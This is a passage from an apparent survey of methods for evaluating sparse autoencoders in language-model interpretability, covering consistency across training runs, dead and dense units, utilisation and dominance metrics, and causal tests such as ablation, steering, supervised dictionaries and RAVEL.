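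Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with an L1 penalty more consistent than TopK SAEs, but in Song and colleagues' tests the standard L1 design scored only 0.47 for consistency. Dead and rarely active units may explain the disagreement, since Song and colleagues' L1 dictionaries had many of them and their average included every unit.

The number of active units can affect recurrence more than the dictionary's design does. In Lim and colleagues' TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, 64% of units recurred in both other runs at K = 64, 56% at K = 128 and 3% at K = 256. Most units at K = 256 almost never fired, but even among the live ones only about 16% recurred. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that the share of units that persist across seeds is often under half, and recommends reporting it alongside reconstruction loss. That is sensible, but the percentage means little without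 the matching rule, the dictionary width and the number of active units.

Training several dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues also tried to predict consistency from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable unit, a classifier using six simple statistics ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. Such a classifier could help researchers choose units for further study with little compute.

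### The same space, divided differently

Some units may fail to recur because two runs find the same region of activation space but divide it along different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 TopK dictionaries trained on one layer of GPT-2. For each unit, they counted how many of the 95 other runs contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of units were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

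Removing random sets of stable units did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing sets of unstable units four times as large. The researchers used larger sets of unstable units because those units fire less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable units and 11% of those of stable units, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable units and 32% of those of stable units.

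The unstable units' directions were also less spread out, with an effective dimension of about 59 to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable units. The main directions they covered in one run accounted well for the unstable units in another. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features spread through 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a single plane. Units for the first group reappeared almost every time. Units for the second group reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the space they covered was more similar across runs than chance would explain.

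This partly answers the objection, because the unstable units matter little to claims about the whole dictionary, such as how much of the activity it captures. But average loss on ordinary text can't show whether a unit matters on the few inputs a researcher cares about.

The shared-region account is also weaker than the plane example suggests. The unstable units cover an effective 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's activations here, so knowing that a unit lies somewhere in that region reveals little about what it represents. The account also would not support claims about individual units. If the data allow many divisions of a region, a researcher can report the region but has no grounds for treating one run's division as the network's own. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that this mechanism explains every unstable unit.

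Lim and colleagues found that units with many close neighbours were more likely to recur, and that crowding was the best single predictor among the six. They had expected crowded units to be less consistent, since a crowded region seems to leave more ways to divide it. The result counts against the simplest version of the shared-region account but doesn't refute the account itself, because units can lie in the same low-dimensional region without being close neighbours.

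### Training for greater consistency

Agreement between training runs is evidence that the data shaped the units only if the runs started from different points, because a shared start can itself make runs agree. *Archetypal SAE* reported more consistent dictionaries after restricting each unit's direction to a blend of typical data points. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the *Archetypal SAE* runs had all started with identical decoder directions. They gave runs of an ordinary TopK SAE a shared start too, and measured the distance between runs as 1 minus the mean cosine similarity of matched units. On an image model, the distance was 0.07 for the ordinary SAE with a shared start, 0.24 for the archetypal SAE and 0.43 for an ordinary SAE with random starts. In a language-model test where both designs started at random, the archetypal runs ended about twice as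 far apart as the ordinary ones.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the weights. In TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, the share of live units that met a strict rule for matching across training runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, at K = 40 the number of live units fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared units rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test this by training one of that size without the penalty.

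Automated interpretability scores stayed about the same. The success rate for steering (adding a unit's direction to change the model's output) rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 units sampled from the penalised dictionary, because the language model produced no valid description for them. If those count as failures, the rate is 8.0%.

The starting point was also unusually low. Before the penalty, under 10% of units had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues found 64% at K = 64 on the same layer of the same model. Their dictionaries were half as wide, and training length may explain much of the remaining gap. Among their units that recurred in either all or none of the other runs, the share that recurred in all rose from 15% after 50 million training tokens to 76% after a billion.

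*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) ties each unit's encoder to its decoder by requiring the product of the encoder row and decoder direction to equal 1. This made dictionaries from different runs more similar, nearly eliminated dead units and improved reconstruction. It also helped on a test of removing misleading cues from a classifier, except in the sparsest dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, where standard training was slightly better. But the rule would not prevent absorption in the toy example, because every member of the family, from faithful to absorbed, satisfies it.

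Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, started from the theory and made three cumulative changes to a TopK SAE: allowing negative activations, penalising overlap between directions that are likely to be active together, and replacing the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over several steps. They also checked whether matched units fire on the same inputs, by dividing the number active in both dictionaries by the number active in either. The last column below gives the misleading-cue test result, where higher is better.

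| Design, on Pythia-160M | Mean matched cosine | Overlap of active units | Squared error | Cue removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 | 0.38 |
| With negative activations | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 | 0.33 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
| With multi-step encoder as well | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 | 0.29 |

Allowing negative activations improved consistency the most but made reconstruction and cue removal somewhat worse. The full design was almost perfectly consistent on artificial data, but on the real network it was the least consistent of the four, even though it had the best reconstruction.

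The overlap column probably matters most to anyone who uses units to describe particular inputs. Each dictionary had 40 active units per token, so an overlap of 0.40 means two TopK runs shared only about 23 of the 40. Nelson and colleagues prove that a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activations.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the units that recurred most often across several runs. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. Its average interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, while its cue-removal score fell from 0.27 to 0.26. The method requires several full training runs, and it discards units that appeared in only one run, including any that are interpretable.

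### Consistent and wrong

A training procedure can produce the same wrong dictionary every time. In the toy family, an L1 penalty drives every run to the absorbed dictionary. Any two such runs would have a mean matched cosine of 1 for their live units, but neither would have a unit that fires on every mammal. TopK runs with K = 2 would look less consistent, although some might end close to the faithful dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found that L1 dictionaries were much more consistent than TopK ones at similar sparsity, with 81% of units stable compared with 52%. The toy example can't show that absorption caused this difference, but it does show that more consistent units aren't necessarily better.

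Setting L0 too low could have a similar effect, because training then moves away from the true dictionary wherever it starts. Song and colleagues warn that high consistency combined with poor reconstruction may be a sign of this.

Disagreement is also weak evidence that units are bad. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 units on artificial data with 80 features. The dictionaries matched the true features with a mean cosine of 0.95 but one another at only 0.77, because several units could represent the same feature and different runs used different ones. If a network has only one correct dictionary, two that disagree can't both be correct, but each may still contain many correct units. In the toy layer, a run that ended at δ = 0.1 would produce a dictionary that differs slightly from the faithful one but still has a unit that fires on every mammal.

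## What does the number of active units show?

Some units in a trained dictionary never fire. These units take up memory and training time but add nothing to the reconstruction, so researchers usually report how many units are live, meaning they fire at least once on a test sample. They may also report each unit's firing frequency, the share of inputs on which it fires.

A live count treats a unit that fired once the same as one that fires constantly. Utilisation corrects for this by measuring how evenly the live units share the activation. Wang and colleagues define it as

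utilisation = exp(−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)) / (number of live units)

Here p₁, p₂, … are the live units' shares of the total activation over the sample. The numerator is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, which gives an effective number of units. It is 3 if three units split the activation equally, and close to 1 if one unit has nearly all of it.

| On the ten toy inputs | Faithful | Absorbed |
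|---|---|---|
| Live units | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Highest firing frequency | 80% (mammal unit) | 40% (A and B) |
| Shares of total activation | 57%, 29%, 14% | 34%, 49%, 17% |
| Effective number of units | 2.60 | 2.77 |
| Utilisation | 87% | 92% |

The number of live units doesn't distinguish the two dictionaries, and utilisation wrongly ranks the absorbed dictionary above the faithful one. The faithful dictionary's mammal unit fires on both dogs and pigs, so it has more than half of the activation. The absorbed dictionary splits this activation between two units, which makes the shares more even.

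Using all units equally often is a doubtful goal for real networks too, because some features are much more common than others. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data with unequal frequencies, in which a small share of the features accounts for most of the firings. A perfect dictionary for that data would have low utilisation.

The formula also ignores dead units. A dictionary of 65,536 units scores 100% even if only two ever fire, as long as they are equally active, so utilisation means little without the number of live units. Wang and colleagues report that their Cross-Chunk dictionaries, which learn to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage, had over five times the utilisation of an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. The Cross-Chunk dictionaries were also the best at matching passages from the same document, but one comparison is weak evidence that using units evenly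 is valuable in itself.

### When is a unit dead?

Whether a unit counts as dead depends on how many tokens researchers check. If a unit fires on one token in 100,000, independently each time, it has an 89% chance of not firing in a sample of 12,000 tokens and a 30% chance of not firing in 122,000. In 10 million tokens it is almost certain to fire. Zhang and Wang used samples of about 12,000 and 122,000 tokens for different parts of one study, while Gao and colleagues called a unit dead only if it had not fired in 10 million. The count also depends on the text, since a unit that fires on French may look dead on a sample of English.

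Many papers also count units that fire very rarely as dead. Zhang and Wang checked 610 dictionaries on 122,000 tokens and found that almost every unit fired at least once. When they counted every unit that fired on fewer than one token in 1,000 as dead, the average share of dead units ranged from 19% to 50% across the collections they tested.

A threshold like this can make "dead" units unavoidable. If a dictionary has an L0 of 40, at most 40,000 units can each fire on at least one token in 1,000, because 40,000 × 0.001 = 40. In a dictionary of 65,536 units, at least 39% must then count as dead, even if each matches a rare feature. This limit may explain much of the pattern Zhang and Wang found across designs. The share of dead units was highest for BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, which had a median L0 of about 50, and close to zero for Gated dictionaries, which had a median L0 of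 1,383.

### Why units die and how training revives them

If a unit's weighted sum plus offset is negative on every input, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so the loss provides no gradient for improving them. A TopK unit that never ranks among the K largest has the same problem.

Early remedies gave dead units new weights during training, or supplied an artificial training signal known as a ghost gradient. By 2024 the problem had become serious in large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues cite one by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million units were live, and found up to 90% dead units in their own tests when they took no countermeasures. Two changes helped most:

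- They started each unit's encoder row equal to its decoder direction, so that at first every unit read along the direction it wrote.
- They added a second loss term that trains some of the dead units to rebuild whatever the live units have missed.

With both changes, only 7% of units were dead in a dictionary of 16 million units for GPT-4. This solved much of the practical problem of dead units, but the second term rewards reconstruction, so it can make a dead unit active again without making it match a feature.

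*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* offers a newer explanation, in which overlapping directions are a major cause of dead units. When several directions are similar, a small change in the input can change which of them gives the best sparse description. An SAE's encoder has only one step, so it has difficulty learning a rule that changes this abruptly.

The paper tests the idea on artificial data with 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, 16 of them active at a time. Few units died when the directions were unrelated, but 97.7% of the units in a TopK dictionary died when the directions shared a large common component. The paper's own design adds a penalty on squared activations and reduces the L1 penalty for units that are already active. On the same data, 40.9% of its units died.

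The results on Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of 131,072 units, show why a higher live count isn't always an improvement:

| L0 (approximate) | TopK: dead units | TopK: explained variance | New design: dead units | New design: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88% | 0.51 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 64 | 80% | 0.58 | 45% | 0.40 |
| 128 | 80% | 0.66 | 39% | 0.47 |

At an L0 of about 32, the new design had nearly four times as many live units but explained less than half as much variance. The TopK dictionaries were trained without the second loss term that Gao and colleagues recommend. This makes the comparison a fairly good test of the explanation, but it probably makes TopK look worse than it would in normal use.

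On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the new design had fewer dead units at an L0 of about 32 (1.3% against 13.9%) but more at about 16 (6.6% against 2.3%). At an L0 of about 128, the most active tenth of units accounted for 86% of the total activation in the TopK dictionary and 48% in the new one. The paper treats the more even spread as an improvement, but we can't tell which figure better matches the network without knowing how unevenly the network uses its features.

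### A live unit is not a feature

The number of live units depends heavily on the dictionary's width and training objective, so it is not a reliable estimate of how many features the network has.

The toy layer has three features. Suppose we add two new kinds of input, a dog in a car (m + c) and a pig in a car (m + p + c), and train a wide dictionary with an L1 penalty. On the dog in the car, separate units for m and c have a total activation of 2, while a single unit pointing along m + c has an activation of only √2. A single unit for the pig in the car also lowers the total activation. The dictionary that reconstructs exactly with the lowest penalty therefore has five live units, one for each kind of input, although the network still has three features.

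Dorrell shows that each unit in a wide enough dictionary covers a single ray, meaning inputs whose activations differ only in strength, so the number of live units reflects the variety of the data. A milder version of this occurs in real dictionaries, where general units split into more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found that a unit for base64 text (binary data written as characters) split into units for its digits, its letters and encoded ASCII text.

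The count can also be far too low. This is unavoidable for the dictionaries that *SynthSAEBench* recommends, because they have only a quarter as many units as the data have features.

### Dense units

Some units have the opposite problem and fire on a large share of inputs. Researchers often call a unit dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Many have suspected that dense units are a fault of training. They seem to defeat the purpose of a sparse dictionary, and a concept that applies to a third of all text is hard to describe from examples.

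Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this suspicion on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of all of one dictionary's dense units from the network's activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. This new dictionary had very few dense units. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of units that were not dense, the new dictionary still had many dense units. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense units. Dense units therefore seem to reflect something in the activations themselves.

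Many dense units come in pairs that read and write along nearly opposite directions. A likely reason is that an ordinary unit cannot have a negative activation. Suppose the network stores a token's position in a sentence along one line, with early positions on one side of the average and late positions on the other. A dictionary then needs one unit for each side, and each will fire on roughly half of all tokens. Dorrell derives such pairs from the training objective for data that lie along a single line. This fits well with the retraining experiment, since the line would come from the network and the split into two units from the objective. Such pairs are another reason why a live count can exceed the number of features.

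Sun and colleagues identified several things that dense units track:

| Kind of dense unit | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context | The topic or entity under discussion, which differs from text to text |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its prediction over possible next tokens |
| Alphabet | Next tokens that begin with a particular letter |
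| Part of speech | The grammatical category of the current word |
| Principal component | The directions along which activations vary most |

Some of these are easy to check. One alphabet unit fired on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. The context units are less certain. Sun and colleagues steered the model's continuations with pairs of these units, then used a language model to classify which unit of the pair each continuation fitted. For the eleven pairs that worked best, 2 to 5% of continuations were rated unclear when the examples of the units' firing came from the same text, compared with 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts. If these units do take on a new meaning in each text, they will score poorly on automated interpretability tests, which use one description for all texts.

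Deleting dense units or penalising them in training would improve the density score, but it could discard real information about position, or a signal that the model uses to control how confident its predictions are. In the toy pair, the faithful mammal unit fires on 80% of inputs, while no unit in the absorbed dictionary fires on more than 40%, so a penalty on dense units would favour absorption.

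High density can still be a warning sign. Zhang and Wang found a JumpReLU dictionary in which about 10% of units fired on more than 90% of tokens, compared with a typical share of a few hundredths of a percent. So many separate properties seem unlikely to apply to nearly every token. It makes sense to find out what dense units do before deciding whether to keep them.

### Do the most active units represent one concept each?

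Most evaluations give every unit equal weight. Zhang and Wang argue that this hides problems in the units that matter most, and propose weighting units by dominance. A unit's dominance on one input is its share of the total activation there:

dominance of unit i on input x = hᵢ(x) / (h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x))

A unit's mean dominance is its dominance averaged over all inputs. The faithful mammal unit has a dominance of 1 on each of the four dogs, 0.5 on each of the four pigs and 0 on the two cars, so its mean dominance is 0.6. In the absorbed dictionary, A and B each have a mean dominance of 0.4.

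Across more than 600 dictionaries, the ten units that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input. If all units had equal shares, ten units in a dictionary of 16,384 would account for 0.06%. The top 30 units accounted for a median of 13%. Activation tended to be more concentrated in sparser dictionaries. Zhang and Wang find this surprising, but some of it is arithmetic, because each active unit has a larger average share when fewer are active.

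To check whether dominant units represent one concept each, Zhang and Wang built a ranking test called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation). It works as follows:

1. Rank the units by mean dominance, divide them into four quarters, and sample 20 units from each.
2. Show a language model the 20 passages on which a unit fires most strongly, and ask for a one-sentence description.
3. Choose three other passages, on which the unit's activation is high, medium and low.
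4. Give a judge the description and the three passages, without the activations, and ask it to rank them by how strongly the unit fires.
5. Repeat this for 20 sets of passages. The unit's score is the share of sets that the judge ranks in exactly the right order.

Guessing would score about 17%, since three passages have six possible orders. The test uses differences in strength that a yes-or-no test leaves out. For each of 80 artificial units, Zhang and Wang compared a correct description with one that swapped the strong and medium cases. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80, while yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

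The most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, and the other three quarters scored 64.1%. This gap of 2.3 percentage points is less than half a question out of 20. About 65% of the dictionaries showed a gap in this direction. The gap was largest for BatchTopK (5.9 points) and TopK (5.1 points), while Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries showed a small, statistically insignificant gap in the opposite direction. Zhang and Wang suggest that those two designs had too many active units for dominance to mean much.

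The gap was still about two points when the researchers compared dominant units with others that fired about as often, and longer descriptions did not remove it. But its size depended heavily on which language models served as explainer and judge, ranging from 3.3 to 18.8 points across four combinations in six dictionaries. The results on larger models were also weaker. Only 42 to 50% of the dictionaries for three Qwen3 models showed the gap, which is no more than chance would produce, compared with 75% for Gemma-2-9B.

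In artificial data with 128 known concepts, dominant units in 71 of 105 dictionaries separated their best-matching concept from the second best less clearly than other units did. But their average correlation with the best-matching concept was higher, at 0.45 compared with 0.27. Dominant units may therefore follow a real concept quite closely while also responding to others.

The test also leaves out most rare units. A unit qualified only if it fired in at least 80 passages, usually from a sample of 1,600 passages of 16 tokens each. At that sample size, even the least dominant quarter contained only units that fired in at least 5% of passages, so the study compares very common units with fairly common ones.

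Zhang and Wang describe dominant units as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only a share of the dictionary's activation. Large activity can have little effect on the output, as shown in the section on reconstruction. Checking dominant units separately is still reasonable because they appear in so many explanations, but the measured gap is too small to conclude that they are generally unreliable.

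### Two live units, one direction

Zhang and Wang also looked for near-duplicates, defined as pairs of units whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They ignored units that never fired in the sample, because dead units can stay close to their random starting directions and match one another for that reason alone. In the median dictionary, units in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average live unit.

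That is a clear excess, but near-duplicates were fairly rare. Depending on the design, between 0.2% and 3.8% of units in the dominant quarter had one. They were much more common among the ten most dominant units, of which 21 to 40% had one.

For example, in a TopK dictionary of 65,536 units for Pythia-160M, one unit fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Their encoder rows have a cosine similarity of 0.21, while their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74. Adding either decoder direction to the model's activations after phrases such as "The committee's primary" made "aim" more likely by a similar amount. The effects of the two directions also rose and fell together across 18 prompts.

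Zhang and Wang call this pattern sharding, because several units write the same direction on different occasions. A live count treats the two units as separate, and each would probably get a sensible description. But anyone tracing how the model prepares for a noun would find a different unit depending on the word before it. The example is only suggestive, since the researchers chose "aim" after an exploratory search. A similarity of 0.74 also leaves about 45% of each direction's squared length unshared, so each unit may write something specific to it in addition to the common part.

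Checking for near-duplicates does identify the better dictionary in the toy pair. The decoder directions of A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.71, just above the threshold, and the two units never fire together. But this check is less reliable when the network's own features overlap, as is the average decoder similarity that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use to check L0.

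## What does changing a unit show about its causal role?

A unit can fire for only one concept, recur in every training run and still have no effect on what the network does next. Researchers test for an effect with an intervention, in which they change the unit's activation, run the remaining layers and compare the output with the original. The third of the four claims a score might support, that the network uses a feature, depends on this kind of evidence. Shi and colleagues also require an intervention for the strongest claims on their scale.

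### Ways to change a unit

The common interventions differ mainly in the value that replaces the unit's activation:

- Zero ablation sets it to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value the unit had on another input, chosen at random.
- Steering adds some amount of the unit's direction, or "clamps" the unit by holding its activation at a chosen value, as in *Steering LLMs?* (2026).
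- Swapping copies the value from a particular second input, which differs from the first in a known way.

All of these move the rebuilt activation along the unit's decoder direction d. If the unit's activation goes from h to h′, the rebuilt activation changes by

(h′ − h) d

Dictionaries don't rebuild activations perfectly, so researchers also have to keep the reconstruction error out of the comparison. If they replaced the original activation with a reconstruction that lacks one unit, the error would cause some of the change in output. Karvonen and colleagues usually add the error back after changing the unit. Researchers can instead compare reconstructions with and without the unit.

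### Choosing the replacement value

Suppose a neuron in a later layer measures how much of the mammal direction m an activation contains, and outputs ReLU(amount − 0.5). On a dog it outputs 0.5. In the faithful dictionary, the mammal unit fires with strength 1 on eight of the ten toy inputs, so its average is 0.8. The three kinds of ablation give different answers about how much the unit matters to this neuron on a dog:

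| Replacement | Activation afterwards | Fall in the neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.8 m | 0.2 |
| Value from a random input | m four times in five, otherwise 0 | 0.1 on average |

Zeroing compares the unit's activation with no activation, averaging compares it with its usual level, and resampling measures how much it matters that the value came from this input and not another. The results differ so much here because the unit is dense, meaning that it fires on most inputs. The choice of method matters less for sparse units. If a unit fires with strength 10 on one token in 1,000, its average is 0.01, so zeroing and averaging do almost the same thing to it, and a resampled value is nearly always zero.

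Interventions can also create activations that never arise from real inputs. Zeroing the mammal unit on a pig leaves p, which represents a pig that is not a mammal. Resampling keeps the unit's value within its normal range, but it can still produce an abnormal combination of unit values. For example, replacing the mammal unit's value on a pig with its value on a car also sets it to zero.

Steering often goes further outside the normal range. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, set units to five times their highest recorded activation. Karvonen and colleagues, in one test, clamp units to negative values, which an ordinary unit never has. A large change in output may then result from the abnormal activation and reveal little about the concept. It helps to repeat the test at several strengths, including some that the unit reaches by itself.

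### Ablation and steering on the toy pair

Unit A writes m, like the faithful mammal unit, but is silent on pigs.

| Intervention | Faithful mammal unit | Absorbed unit A |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero on a dog | m becomes 0 | m becomes 0 |
| Set to zero on a pig | m + p becomes p | No change |
| Add 1 on a car | c becomes c + m | c becomes c + m |
| Clamp to 1 on a pig | No change | m + p becomes 2m + p |

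Zeroing the mammal unit removes "mammal" from all eight mammals. Zeroing unit A removes it only from the dogs, because unit B supplies it for the pigs. A researcher who tested only dogs would wrongly conclude that A carries all of the network's mammal information.

Because the two units have identical decoder directions, adding the same fixed amount of either one has the same effect on any given input, so this form of steering can't reveal the absorption. Clamping can reveal it, because the effect of clamping a unit depends on how strongly that unit was already firing.

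### Three conclusions to keep apart

Researchers often fail to distinguish three conclusions that need different evidence. The weakest is that the unit's direction can influence the output. Successful steering is enough to show this, but the network may seldom or never use the direction that way without intervention.

A stronger conclusion is that the network normally uses the direction. To support it, researchers need to test inputs on which the unit fires without intervention, and show that removing or replacing its activation changes the output. Finding no effect is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may compensate, or the test inputs may not require the feature.

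*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) illustrates the second problem. It ranks the 32,768 units of a Pythia-70M dictionary by their estimated causal effect and checks the ranking against 56 units that earlier work had linked to subject–verb agreement. On sentences that test agreement, the top 5% of the ranking included 55 of the 56. On general text, the same method found only 4% of them. A researcher who used only general text would have dismissed nearly all of these units.

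Third, a unit's label may not describe its influence. Most labels are based on the inputs that activate the unit, which depend on its encoder. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats each unit as a pair of directions and separately examines which input tokens activate it and which output tokens it promotes. These can differ. An explainer would label unit A "dog", and zeroing A changes only dogs. But adding A to a pig gives 2m + p, which is more "mammal" and no less "pig", so "dog" is a poor description of what the unit adds.

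### Units that match a feature but stay silent

Researchers can use artificial data to check whether a unit that points along a known feature also fires when that feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* does this with a small model that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and keeps 22 of them. The paper matches each kept feature to the unit with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring sign, and counts the feature as recovered if the similarity is at least 0.9. It then presents the feature alone 500 times and records whether the matched unit ever fires.

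In a TopK dictionary with four active units per input, all 22 features counted as recovered, but two of the matched units were silent, meaning they never fired for their feature. With 13 active units per input, 18 features counted as recovered, and three of the matched units were silent. The paper's headline figure of 77% silent matches is much higher, but it comes from an earlier run and includes the best match for each of the 22 features, even though most of those matches fell below the 0.9 threshold.

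The two silent matches in the first dictionary had similarities above 0.999. The model had stored two pairs of features, with the features in each pair in opposite directions, much like the two features that share one number in the first section. The dictionary learned one unit for each pair. Since an ordinary unit can't be negative, it fired for one feature of the pair and stayed silent for the other. The matching ignored sign, so it counted the unit as a match for both.

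This is partly a fault in the matching rule, because a rule that respected sign would have rejected both matches. But the case also shows that steering can promote a feature for which the unit never fires in normal operation, here by setting the unit to a negative value. In five opposite pairs, this steering changed the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average, while ablation had no effect.

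The paper also tested a public GPT-2 small dictionary with 83 concepts, but only seven had a good match. One of those seven units never fired for its concept, but seven units are too few to give a reliable rate for real networks.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for public dictionaries for a Llama model. It examined 2,872 units whose decoder directions closely matched one token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model. Each unit fired on its token at least once in 4,096 sequences of text. Ablating the unit lowered the token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes its probability, in 88% of cases, and changed it by more than 0.1 in 70%. However, firing at least once is a weak test, and units tied to single tokens are probably among the easiest to match correctly.

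### Testing against a supervised dictionary

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) judges dictionaries by comparing them with one built from known answers. The test task, which earlier researchers had studied closely in GPT-2 small, is to complete a sentence with the correct name. A typical prompt mentions Mary and John, then mentions John again as the giver of a book, and stops where the recipient's name, "Mary", should come. Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that appears once, the name that is repeated, and the order in which they first appear.

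The supervised dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute:

direction for a value = average activation on prompts with that value − average activation on all prompts

The researchers rebuild an activation by adding the three directions for the prompt's values to the overall average. They compare this dictionary with SAEs on three tests.

The sufficiency test replaces the network's activations with reconstructions, as loss recovered does, but measures performance on the task. It uses the logit difference, which is the log of how many times more probable "Mary" is than "John" in the model's output. If replacing the activations lowers this from 3.0 to 2.7, the score is 2.7/3.0 = 0.9.

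**Necessity.** They remove the reconstruction and keep only what the dictionary missed, added to the average activation:

replacement = x̄ + (x − x̂)

If the dictionary captured everything relevant to the task, removing the reconstruction should reduce performance as much as mean ablation does. Suppose mean ablation lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.5, and removing the reconstruction lowers it to 1.0. The score is the ratio of the two drops, 2.0/2.5 = 0.8, so the part that the dictionary missed still supports some of the behaviour.

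These two tests assess the dictionary as a whole. In the toy pair, both dictionaries rebuild everything, so both would get perfect scores. In work on vision, *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) offers high scores on similar measures, sufficiency and "comprehensiveness", as evidence that its concepts are faithful.

The **sparse control** test measures whether researchers can edit one attribute of a prompt by changing only a few units. They take a second prompt that differs only in that attribute, such as one with a different name in place of "Mary". A search procedure then removes units from the first prompt's activation and adds units from the second's, up to k in total, to bring the first activation as close as possible to the second. The score is the share of prompts on which this edit gives the same prediction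 as replacing the whole activation with the second. The test doesn't use labels, so a dictionary can score well even if nobody understands its units.

Counting changes isn't enough to identify a good dictionary. Turning a pig into a dog takes one change in the faithful dictionary, removing a unit, and two in the absorbed dictionary, removing B and adding A. Turning a pig into a car takes three changes in the faithful dictionary and only two in the absorbed one. Both dictionaries average two changes over all six possible edits between dogs, pigs and cars. A lookup-table dictionary with one unit per input would never require more than two.

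Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. Turning a pig into a dog removes half of the reconstruction in the faithful dictionary and all of it in the absorbed one, so by this measure the edit is more precise in the faithful dictionary.

In GPT-2 small, edits with the supervised dictionary needed to remove only one direction and add one, and they agreed with full replacement more than 80% of the time. SAEs trained only on prompts of this kind could edit the order of the names with up to six changes, but could edit the unrepeated name only slightly. SAEs trained on general text often needed 32 changes or more to have a noticeable effect, and some of those edits removed nearly the whole reconstruction. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so newer ones might do better. It also matters whether partly random dictionaries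 would do as well, since Korznikov and colleagues found that they match trained ones on standard metrics.

A dictionary can miss something that the network uses. At one place in the network, the repeated and unrepeated names had similar causal importance: removing either changed the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet the SAEs learned many clear units for the unrepeated names and few for the repeated ones, whose directions were slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the directions for the unrepeated names, the SAEs learned more units for the repeated ones. Training had favoured the attribute with the larger activations.

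### Changing one fact about Paris

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether researchers can change one fact about an entity without changing others. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, a test of the country attribute goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt about Paris and another about Tokyo, and encode the activations at the city names.
2. Train a mask that selects which units to swap, rewarding it both for changing the country and for leaving other attributes alone.
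3. Copy the selected units' values from Tokyo to Paris, decode the result and put it back into the model.
4. Check whether the model now places Paris in Japan. The share of successes is the cause score.
5. Check whether it still gives French as the language of Paris. The share of such attributes left unchanged is the isolation score.

The final score is the average of the two rates, so if the country changes in 70% of cases and the other attributes stay the same in 90%, the score is 0.8. The baseline is about 0.5, not zero, because doing nothing would preserve every attribute and swapping the whole activation would change every attribute, and each would score about 0.5. As an upper reference, Karvonen and colleagues use a supervised method that learns its own directions. It scored 0.87.

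RAVEL measures an effect on behaviour because it uses the model's answers. But it tests all the units that the mask selects together, and there can be thousands of them. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, applied this procedure to the countries of cities in three dictionaries of about 65,000 units. The masks selected 2,828, 3,654 and 12,900 units. Many of these probably contributed little, since over 5,000 of the 12,900 had too few measurable effects for further study. Even so, a good score doesn't show that the dictionary has a single "country" unit or a small group of such units.

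### Measuring damage to a probe

Swapping or steering a few important units can change behaviour even when many other units also carry the concept, so Karvonen and colleagues developed two further tests. Zeroing units is stricter, because a concept disappears completely only if researchers have found all the units that carry it.

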